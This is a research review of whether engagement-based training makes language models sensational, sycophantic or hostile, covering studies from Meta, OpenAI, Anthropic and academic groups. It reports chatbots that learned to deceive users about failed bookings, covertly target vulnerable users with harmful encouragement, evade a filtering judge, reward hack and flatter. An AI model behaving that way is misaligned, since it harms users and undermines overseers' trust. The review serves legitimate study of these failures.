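Language models rewarded for attention have learned to invent details, write clickbait and use more populist slogans. Nobody seems to have shown that such a model learns to insult people or try to anger them, partly because few researchers have looked. The closest evidence is the increased use of populist slogans, which comes from an experiment with simulated readers.

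### Training on the winning message

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign messages from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou told the models to write posts that would get the most likes while staying faithful to the facts.

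For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages for 20 simulated readers. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, played every reader from a short description of a character, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* or the washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each reader commented on the two messages and then picked the one they would "like", buy from or vote for.

El and Zou kept the message that most readers preferred, threw away the other, and fine-tuned the model on the winners. Fine-tuning of this kind reduces a number called the loss:

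*L* = −E[log *π*(*m* | *a*)]

Here *a* is the source, such as a news article, and *m* is the winning message, including the reasoning the model wrote before it. *π*(*m* | *a*) is the probability that the model writes *m* when given *a*, and E is the average over all training examples. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write the winning messages. Losing messages do not appear in the formula, so the model learns only by imitating its own winning messages.

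In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the readers had said:

*L* = −E[log *π*(*m* | *a*)] − *λ* E[Σ log *π*(*tᵢ* | *a*, *m*₁, *m*₂)]

The sum runs over the 20 readers, *tᵢ* is the comment by reader *i*, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two messages. El and Zou set *λ*, which controls how much the comments count, to 1. They hoped the comments would teach the model which parts of a message worked, because a vote applies to the whole message.

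The first version is close to what the operator of an AI content farm does after checking the view counts, which is to make more of whatever did best. One difference is that a payout grows with the audience, whereas a message that wins by 11 votes to 9 counts as much here as one that wins by 20 to 0. If a share *p* of messages is provocative, and a provocative message beats a mild one with probability *q*, then the provocative share of the winners is:

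*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q*

Suppose that 10% of messages are provocative, as in the earlier example. They make up 19% of the winners if they always beat mild messages, and 13% if they beat them two-thirds of the time. A single round of this training therefore cannot double the share of provocative messages. El and Zou's models trained on their winning messages only once, so large changes would have been surprising.

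### What changed after training

El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 new items for each task. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, judged whether each message had a particular fault. The table shows the percentage that did. "Winners" means training on the winning messages alone, and "plus comments" means the second version.

| Fault | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, winners | Qwen, plus comments | Llama, untrained | Llama, winners | Llama, plus comments |
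|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitch misrepresents the product | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Campaign message uses populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Campaign message contains disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| News post contains disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| News post encourages unsafe acts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

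El and Zou report that a 7.5% boost in engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation. The trained Qwen's posts won 57.5% of contests against the untrained Qwen's, 7.5 points more than half. The share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49.

In Llama's news posts, by contrast, disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though the posts won 52.4% of contests against the untrained version's. So a model can please these readers more while producing less disinformation. Llama's posts also contained more disinformation before training than Qwen's did after it.

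"Disinformation" here means only that the judge found numbers in a message that were not in the source. In one example, an article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote that it had killed 80. That is an error, but this check would also flag a correct figure that the model remembered from elsewhere, and it would miss a false accusation that contained no numbers.

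Some of the other headline figures are less impressive in absolute terms. The reported 16.3% increase in the promotion of harmful behaviour, for example, is a rise from 1.60% to 1.86%, or about three more posts in 1,024.

El and Zou also pair benefits from some training runs with harms from others. They report a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain came from training Llama on winners alone, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. In the elections task, they pair Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation and a 12.5% rise in populism from a Qwen run that gained only 2.4% in votes.

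The faults became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, despite the instruction to stay faithful. El and Zou judged each set of messages three times to reduce noise in the judging, but they don't report repeating the training, so some of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

People also checked 20 of the judge's decisions for each measure. They disagreed with four on unsafe acts and two on each of the other measures. That is reasonable agreement, but 20 examples are too few to show whether the judge wrongly flags 1% or 2% of harmless messages. Errors that small matter because the measured rates are so low, although they should affect messages from before and after training about equally.

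### Simulated readers and real ones

El and Zou repeated the experiment with different simulated readers, described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist rhetoric rose again, as did misrepresentation in sales pitches. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Disinformation in news posts rose in only one of the four training runs, so that result seems to depend heavily on who the simulated readers are.

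El and Zou also tested one model on real people, who saw pairs of sales pitches and said which would make them more likely to buy the product. They chose the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to its 55.9% success rate with simulated readers. The result is statistically significant, but El and Zou treated every answer as independent even though the answers came from only 38 people.

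This test does not show that people reward deception. It covered 49 products, and 2.6% of the trained model's pitches misrepresented the product, so people probably saw only one or two misleading pitches. El and Zou did not test the campaign messages or news posts on people. They point out that real users know things from outside the simulation and may punish posts that contain made-up claims.

Research on persuasion provides better evidence about real people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive. Training or prompting that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. Changing someone's mind is different from getting their attention, but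 these results make it more plausible that El and Zou's findings about falsehood would carry over to people.

Simulated readers are also poor at predicting clicks. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, tested models on past experiments in which Upworthy, a website known for viral headlines, randomly showed people different headlines for the same article. Given two headlines with a clear winner, the models had to pick the one that had drawn more clicks. Qwen3-8B, one of the two models El and Zou trained, was right 53.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 was right 72.1% of the time.

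After Jung and An trained the same Qwen model on records of real clicks, it was right 86.5% of the time. The training also removed the model's mistaken preference for headlines with question marks, which readers clicked less often. A writing model trained to appeal to simulated readers could therefore learn tricks that don't work on people and miss some that do.

The simulated readers in *Moloch's Bargain* also had fewer options than people on a real platform. On the social media task, they had to pick which of two posts they would "like". They could not scroll past both, share one or reply in anger. A post that infuriates half its audience could do well on X but lose this contest, so the experiment may understate what a model would learn from engagement.

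El and Zou presented the work at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, with the same main figures. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication. In *"Moloch's bargain"?*, the linguistics blog Language Log welcomed the paper as overdue attention to what AI agents learn from social interaction, but did not test the findings.

A replication would take little computing. El and Zou estimate that all their reported experiments took about 75 hours on a single graphics processor. They also tried to fine-tune GPT-4o mini itself. OpenAI's system rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

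### Advertisements trained on real clicks

Meta used the clicks of real people to train a model, AdLlama, to write ad text that people would click on. The model is for Meta's advertising tool, which suggests new versions of an advertiser's text and lets the advertiser decide which to use. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe the training in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*.

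They started with past ads that were identical except for the text, so that a popular image or a well-chosen audience could not explain a difference in clicks. From these they built about 7 million pairs, each with a more successful and a less successful text, and trained a reward model to tell which was which. They then fine-tuned AdLlama to raise the reward model's scores, a process called reinforcement learning. The training tried to maximise:

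E[*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* KL − *α* length(*y*)]

In this formula, *x* is the advertiser's text, *y* is the new version, and *r* is the reward model's score. The KL term is the penalty described earlier for drifting from the starting model, and *β* sets its strength. Jiang and colleagues added the last term because the model tended to write ads that were too long.

The reward model was weak. Given two texts it had not seen, it picked the more successful one only about 57% of the time. Training reliably raised AdLlama's scores, but the text eventually became irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues attributed this to reward hacking and used a version from earlier in the training, which they chose using a second reward model and a small number of human ratings.

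A ten-week test on Facebook in early 2024 included 34,849 American advertisers. Half received AdLlama, and the others received a model that Meta had trained only to imitate good ads. AdLlama raised the share of views that led to a click by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The increase is statistically significant, but its true size could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads.

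This is good evidence that training on clicks works on real people, even with a poor reward model. But it shows little about what AdLlama learned to write. Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether the ads were truthful, exaggerated or hostile. The limitations they list include creativity, following advertisers' instructions and the variety of ads on the platform, but not truthfulness.

Advertising is also an unlikely place to find rage bait, because it has restraints that AI content farms don't. An advertiser wants customers, has a reputation to protect, and reviews every suggestion before it runs. The model also had to rewrite an existing ad, and it learned from one batch of past results, so it couldn't test whether something outrageous would get more clicks.

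### Clickbait headlines and celebrity names

News headlines give a model more freedom to sensationalise. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) describes a model trained on Upworthy's 32,487 headline tests using direct preference optimisation. This method makes the better headline in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely, without a separate reward model. After training, clickbait phrases were 10 to 25 times as common, and the model's vocabulary had shrunk because it overused a few words and stopped using rarer ones.

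Sudhir, a marketing professor at Yale, presents this as reward hacking and proposes a way to prevent it. His work is probably the clearest evidence that real clicks can make a model's style more sensational, but it comes from conference slides with little detail about the method. It also concerns clickbait in general, which includes headlines that promise an unbelievable ending without attacking anybody.

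In 2019, Xu, Wu and colleagues, in *Clickbait?*, rewarded a model for writing sensational headlines. The reward was the score from a second program, which they had trained to distinguish headlines that had drawn many comments from plain machine-written ones. Trained on that reward alone, the model wrote unnatural phrases instead of sensational headlines. The researchers had to balance the reward against imitation of human headlines, and people then judged 60.8% of the model's output sensational. Today's fluent models are much less likely to fail in this way, although AdLlama's repetitive text was a milder form of the same problem.

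In *PushGen*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026) at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, describe a system that writes phone notifications to attract people to videos. They trained a reward model on small live tests in which different users received different notifications for the same video. About 74% of the time, the reward model picked the notification that had received more clicks.

Bie and colleagues explored using this reward model to train the writer through reinforcement learning, but held back. Clicks rose sharply when a notification mentioned a pop idol or a specific number. Training could amplify this until the model added names and numbers unrelated to the video, which they considered unacceptable. They do not report how often this happened, so their account is a warning from an experienced team, not a measurement. It fits the invented numbers in Qwen's news posts.

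Clicks still influence PushGen in two ways. Bie and colleagues removed past notifications that too many people had disliked or that led people to abandon the video quickly. The writer learns from the rest, giving more weight to those that drew more clicks. The reward model then chooses among several new candidates, written in styles such as suspense, emotion and practical advice. In live tests, replacing notifications with PushGen's versions increased clicks on them by 14%.

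This milder use of clicks does not seem to have made the notifications more emotional. Bie and colleagues report the styles of the new notifications that the reward model scored above the old ones, before and after they trained the model that writes them. Suspense accounted for about 14% both times and emotion for about 13%, while practical advice rose from 4% to 11%. However, these categories are broad, and there is no separate one for anger.

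### Likes, replies and reposts

Clicks show only that a headline worked, whereas likes, replies and reposts show how people responded to the post itself. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, used all three to train a very small model to write posts about news articles for Bluesky, a social network similar to X. They scored past posts as follows:

score = 9 × reposts + 4 × replies + likes

They then adjusted the score for how much engagement each author usually received. A new post could not earn real engagement during training, so its reward depended on how closely it resembled a successful past post.

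The model learned to write dull posts rather than start arguments, even though this formula makes a furious reply worth four likes. It wrote varied posts for about 80 training steps, but after 100 it wrote only the article's title and a link. Krishnan and Evans had penalized faults such as repetition, and these penalties could outweigh any reward for a good post, so the safest strategy was to write almost nothing. At other times, the model repeated its instructions.

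After Krishnan and Evans changed the training, the model wrote cheerful posts, including one that compared a $3.9 billion takeover to buying 3.9 billion cookies. They did not measure hostility, and their method did little to encourage it. The reward compared posts mainly by meaning, so a calm post and an angry one about the same article might score similarly. The model was also small and may have been unable to write effective provocations for the training to reinforce.

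A stronger reward based on likes now looks feasible. Jung and An tested a model that had been trained on data from a Chinese platform. The test used 200 new videos, half with unusually many likes per view and half with unusually few. The model classified 78% correctly from text descriptions, compared with 58% for a commercial model without that training. They also cite an earlier study in which a model trained on likes usually identified which of two tweets had been more popular.

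Researchers are starting to use such predictions to train other models. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on people's likes, shares, favourites, dislikes and comments, then used it to provide the reward for a second model. The second model recommends items and does not write posts, and in the experiments its reward was a predicted star rating. The team includes staff of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

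Whoever runs the system can choose how much each kind of response counts. A company that gave comments a large weight and ignored dislikes would reward posts that start arguments, much as Twitter's ranking algorithm seems to have done with replies. Li and colleagues did not test such a weighting.

### Has a model learned to provoke?

El and Zou's measure of populism is the only one in these experiments that comes close to measuring provocation. It rose in all four training runs. Qwen's increase, from 26.69% to 30.01%, amounts to about 34 more messages in 1,024. With a second set of readers, the measure rose in all four runs again, this time by 14% to 25%. One increase the size of Qwen's could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for all eight.

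Even a small preference for populist messages among readers could have produced the increase. If training had exactly reproduced the mix of winning messages, populist messages would have needed to beat the others only about 58% of the time.

In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, the model wrote about standing up to "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution", an attack on a political opponent that would count as inflammatory by most definitions. But the judge looked for charged phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which need not attack anyone, and it could miss an insult that had no such phrase. The 30% figure is therefore not the share of messages that were hostile.

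When models wrote news posts, the task that most resembles social media, El and Zou tested only for added numbers and unsafe advice. They did not measure populism, anger or hostility there.

Their comparison also leaves out any provocation the instructions caused, because they told both the trained and the untrained models to aim for likes. *Polarization by Default* (2026) suggests that instructions can have an effect even without training. In it, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chose posts from Bluesky, Reddit and X under six prompts. They generally preferred more polarised posts. When the prompt asked for engagement, they mostly favoured negative posts, and their treatment of toxic posts differed sharply between engagement and information goals. Current models may therefore already associate engagement with negativity, without any reward for it. The study tested how models choose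 posts rather than how they write them, but a content farm could get provocative posts from such a model simply by asking for engagement.

Some evidence suggests that AI audiences do not reward provocation much. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined a social network whose members are AI agents. Of the agents that posted toxic content, 80% received slightly more engagement on their other posts, while the remaining 20% received far more on their toxic ones. If simulated readers behave similarly, they would teach most models to be civil, but a model that happened to find the right kind of provocation could still be rewarded for it.

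Real readers may be less likely to click on mild headlines. Nieman Lab quotes a study of Upworthy's tests, covering about 105,000 versions of stories and 5.7 million clicks, which found that negative words in a headline increased clicks and positive words reduced them. Because Upworthy assigned headlines at random, this is good evidence that the words themselves affected clicks. A model trained on those clicks would probably become more negative. But a headline can be negative without attacking anyone, for instance because the news is bad, and neither Sudhir nor Jung and An report whether their models learned to attack people.

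## What does a chatbot learn when its own users' reactions are its reward?

A chatbot rewarded for its users' reactions mostly learns to please them, which usually means being warm and agreeable. It can still become inflammatory by taking a user's side against somebody else. Chatbots do this in some real conversations, but nobody seems to have shown how much of it comes from training on users' reactions.

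A public post can gain from angering strangers, but a chatbot is rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down by the person it is talking to, who is unlikely to reward an insult. Using these ratings as reward favours sycophancy, in which a model flatters or agrees with its user even when doing so is untruthful or against the user's interests.

But the people a user complains about are not in the conversation and cannot give a thumbs-down. If someone asks whether their sister was wrong to miss a birthday party, a chatbot that calls the sister selfish may please the user, and the sister's reaction will not affect its reward. The same is true when a user is angry at immigrants or at the other political party. Sycophancy becomes inflammatory when the model endorses or adds to this hostility. Although each answer reaches only one reader, that reader may act on it.

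### Warm goodbyes at Meta

Meta tested this kind of training on users of its chatbot, Meta AI. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a response. They chose it partly because it was correlated with whether people came back. New users whose share of loved responses on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

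Users give a Love reaction to only about 0.1% of the chatbot's responses. Han and colleagues therefore built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had one, and trained a reward model to predict which ones did. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions among real users.

They then fine-tuned versions of a larger model using separate rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7), safety (0.3) and predicted Love (0, 0.1 or 0.3). They tried each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

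| Measure | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions, compared with no Love reward | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Safety score | – | Fell | Fell by a similar amount |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 responses. Its true size could plausibly be from 19% to 37%, and that of the smaller increase from 1% to 19%. These ranges treat every prompt as independent, but one enthusiastic user could have supplied many of them, so the uncertainty is probably greater. Han and colleagues describe the 28% gain as "maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score.

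The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. Meta had picked a signal that correlated with people returning, but people often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average response to have one. The model learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation was over. In one example, it answered a greeting with "Hello! It was nice chatting with you." Both versions trained on Love also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

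Han and colleagues did not measure hostility, and the most visible change was that the chatbot became more cheerful. But the reward model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because users rarely give a refusal a Love reaction, and it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Love reactions also rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People who want help with a relationship are often in conflict with someone, so a chatbot trained to please them has many chances to turn them against that person.

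### Simulated users and easy targets

Meta's researchers balanced heart reactions against helpfulness and safety. An earlier experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), showed that a chatbot can learn to manipulate and deceive users when their approval is its only reward.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers fine-tuned the chatbot on these ratings and repeated the cycle with new conversations until the ratings stopped improving.

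| Task | Simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, steal or be violent | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To pretend the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

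The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and similar training had similar effects on larger Google models. The political task comes closest to inflammatory content. Llama often agreed with users before training, so the ratings strengthened an existing tendency.

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy task with a mixture of users, most of whom rated sensible advice higher. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and gave harmful encouragement only to them. It still did this when their descriptions did not say they were gullible.

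Being rare does not protect vulnerable users. Suppose encouraging a harmful wish gains one point from a vulnerable user and loses one point from anybody else. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a chatbot that encourages everyone loses an average of 0.96 points per conversation, while one that encourages only vulnerable users gains an average of 0.02. Training can still favor the second chatbot's behavior, despite the small gain, because it loses no points by behaving well with everyone else. The same reasoning suggests that a chatbot could learn to be hostile only with users who enjoy hostility, though Williams and colleagues did not test this.

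The main weakness is that Williams and colleagues designed the feedback themselves. They instructed the simulated users in the therapy task to reward encouragement, and they call the advice task's set-up unrealistic. The experiment is good evidence of what training on such ratings does, but it can't show how many real people would give them. They argue that the 2% result makes this matter less, because a small minority would be enough.

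### Two safeguards that often failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into each round of training. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy task, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the chatbot looked safer while still encouraging vulnerable users.

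Those tests missed much of the problem. Training on user feedback often didn't change the scores, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. A general test is unlikely to include the kind of user who triggers the behaviour.

The second safeguard was a model judge, GPT-4o mini, which read the conversations and removed harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. It often helped, but in the booking task it led the chatbot to replace lies about bookings with subtler manipulation. The chatbot learned to discourage people from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

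The judge was good at spotting harmful answers in the therapy and political tasks, where the harm was obvious. But it let some borderline cases through, and the chatbot learned from them to give harmful answers consistently. Filters against inflammatory content may have the same problem, since a lot of hostility towards other people is borderline.

The chatbot's written reasoning was not much help either. When the researchers let it reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so someone who read only the reasoning might have thought the chatbot was being kind.

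### Taking the user's side

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) later analysed 1.5 million real conversations with the chatbot Claude, using software that protects users' privacy. Both lead researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. Severe cases of the most common problem, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

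In one group of severe cases, Claude called other people "pathetic" or "monsters" and praised confrontational plans with phrases such as "kill shot". According to the software's summary, users used these judgements to justify increasingly aggressive actions against neighbours, relatives, business opponents and public figures. In another group, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them.

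This is probably the best evidence from outside the laboratory that flattery can turn into hostility, but the researchers warn that the summaries were not always faithful to the conversations. Claude may also have been right about some of these people, since some partners are abusive. Users nearly always asked for the verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong?"

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations flagged as risky were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up, whether the risk was to beliefs, moral judgements or actions. Training a chatbot directly on these ratings might therefore make such conversations more common. But the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more measured answer. The flagged conversations also included much more than hostility, so the ratings do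 not show that people liked the hostile parts.

Users were less pleased when they had acted on what Claude wrote. Some sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back regretting it. Conversations with signs of this had far fewer thumbs-up than average. These figures leave out people who regretted a message but never told Claude, so quick ratings probably don't reflect all of the damage.

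The researchers then tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into this behaviour. Picking the answers that the reward model preferred neither clearly increased nor clearly reduced the behaviour. That is better than the users' thumbs-up would suggest, but the reward model still offered little protection on these prompts.

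### Do people prefer to be flattered?

Ratings from real conversations can't show whether flattery caused the approval, because people who want flattery may also be more generous raters. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem with three randomized experiments on a total of 2,405 people in the United States.

In the most realistic study, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some got a version that took their side, and others got one that disapproved. Those who got the agreeable version rated its answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

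In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. Those who read an agreeable reply again rated it higher, by up to 15%. Participants then wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read the agreeable reply, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving one. A user who has just been told that they did nothing wrong may be more willing to continue a fight, though this result doesn't mean that the agreeable reply made people hostile.

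The comparison is lopsided, though, because the researchers told the disapproving chatbot to treat people's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to a 2025 preprint of the study. People may just dislike being condemned, in which case a tactful chatbot that challenged them gently might do as well as a flattering one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say that people often took neutral answers as approval. The experiments also relied on participants' stated intentions, so they do not show whether people came back or apologised.

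Existing chatbots already tended to side with the user. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When users of a Reddit forum had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models still endorsed the poster 51% of the time.

### The GPT-4o update

One of the 11 models was a November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, but it was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company did not say whom people were angry at or how often this happened. Still, this is the closest a developer has come to admitting that training on users' reactions may have made a chatbot more inflammatory.

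OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and more recent data, and had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger. It called this an early assessment and did not report testing the thumbs signal on its own.

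A small change in the weights given to reward signals can reverse what a model learns. Suppose the main reward takes one point from a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds three. If the main reward counts for 80% of the total and the thumbs signal for 20%, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.2 points. If the split is 70% to 30%, flattery raises it by 0.2 points.

OpenAI's pre-launch tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. A trial that measures whether people like a model is unlikely to reveal sycophancy, because sycophantic answers can please users.

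OpenAI changed the chatbot's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch checks and promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try new versions early.

### What companies say about using reactions

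OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. According to Fortune, its published rules for its models already stated that the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them". The company clearly did not want this behaviour, but it did not promise in either account to stop training on users' reactions.

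Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the problem started before April. They describe puzzling emails that reached OpenAI's leaders in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Their New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about the spring model, but others overruled the team after trials showed that users kept coming back.

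This partly matches OpenAI's account, which also says the company put the results of user trials ahead of its testers' doubts. But OpenAI emphasises that people liked the model, whereas the New York Times emphasises that they returned to it, which is a measure of engagement. Both could be true, since OpenAI says its trials track usage as well as ratings. The accounts also differ on how clear the warning was, as OpenAI says its hands-on testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more worried about tone and style.

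Users' reactions shaped GPT-4o through more than the thumbs signal. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article from December 2025, describes the company's push to make ChatGPT more popular. A passage from the article, quoted on the personal website ziyunli, attributes much of GPT-4o's success with people to training on comparisons in which users picked the better of two responses. ChatGPT showed users these comparisons millions of times a day, and staff called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on such signals did not improve much on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. If this is right, undoing the April update removed one user signal but left a model already shaped by others.

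OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for "better use of user signals" in an internal memo, according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Futurism interprets this as an attempt to boost engagement even if it makes the models more sycophantic. But the phrase could equally mean choosing signals more carefully, so it doesn't show that OpenAI abandoned what it said in the spring.

The effect of rewarding long-term satisfaction depends on how OpenAI measures it. The Decoder reports that the company still treats returning users as a key measure of success. Someone might return because the chatbot is useful or because it always agrees with them. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants said they were more likely to return to the agreeable version. Rewarding return visits instead of thumbs-up could therefore preserve much of the incentive to flatter.

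Han and colleagues at Meta suggest that future work could train on retention or trust, although they warn that the Love reward on its own would mostly favour a positive tone. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic warn that training reward models on users' ratings could create "problematic incentives". These are the researchers' published views and may differ from company policy.

A company that makes its chatbot less flattering may also upset some of its customers. OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that users protested, partly because they found its replacement cold. An earlier protest had persuaded OpenAI to keep the model. The people who complained had stayed with GPT-4o long after most others had left, so their complaints are weak evidence of what the average user wants. But ChatGPT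 had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, and 0.1% of that is about 800,000 people.

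## What does a model learn from text chosen because it was popular?

A model trained on popular text learns to imitate it, including any provocation that helped make it popular. In the main experiment on this question, training on short, popular tweets made small models worse at reasoning and more likely to follow harmful instructions. Nobody seems to have tested whether the models also wrote more hostile posts.

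### Imitation and scoring

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, a stage called pre-training. Nobody scores the model's own writing at this stage, but popularity still affects what the model learns if developers choose text that many people liked, shared or linked to.

Suppose 10% of posts are provocative, and a provocative post is twice as likely as any other to be popular enough for a developer to keep as training data. About 18% of the kept posts are then provocative, and a model that imitates them perfectly will be provocative about 18% of the time. Imitation training doesn't push the model past that share, whereas training that rewards popularity could keep raising it until the model wrote little else.

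A model can also learn to write provocatively when developers don't choose its training text by popularity. If payouts have already led people to write angrier posts, even a random sample will be angrier. But a chatbot's usual tone also depends on later training, so a model that can imitate an angry post may not do so unless asked.

The difference between imitation and scoring shrinks when developers repeat the cycle. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied models that learn from their own output after people have picked what they like. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures, and a public dataset collects the ones that users chose to enlarge. If people choose among very many outputs and the model imitates their choices perfectly, each round changes the probability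 of an output *x* as follows:

*p*ₜ₊₁(*x*) = *p*ₜ(*x*) × *e*^*r*(*x*) / E[*e*^*r*]

Here *r*(*x*) is how much people like *x*, and E is the average over the model's current outputs. After *t* rounds, the result is the same as fine-tuning on the reward *r* with a drift penalty of 1/*t*, even though the model never receives a score. If provocative outputs have a reward 0.69 higher than others, their odds double every round, as they did for posters earning double pay in the first worked example.

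People who choose among only a few outputs change the model more slowly. Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on simple artificial data and small images, so their results are not yet evidence about text.

### The "Brain Rot" experiment

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, trained models on real tweets, drawn from a set of a million public ones, and defined junk in two ways. Length is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

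| Definition | Junk | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Under 30 tokens, with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total | Over 100 tokens, with 500 or fewer |
| Content | Conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims, clickbait or superficial lifestyle posts | Accurate, thoughtful or educational posts |

GPT-4o mini sorted the tweets by content, and its labels matched those of three human reviewers 76% of the time.

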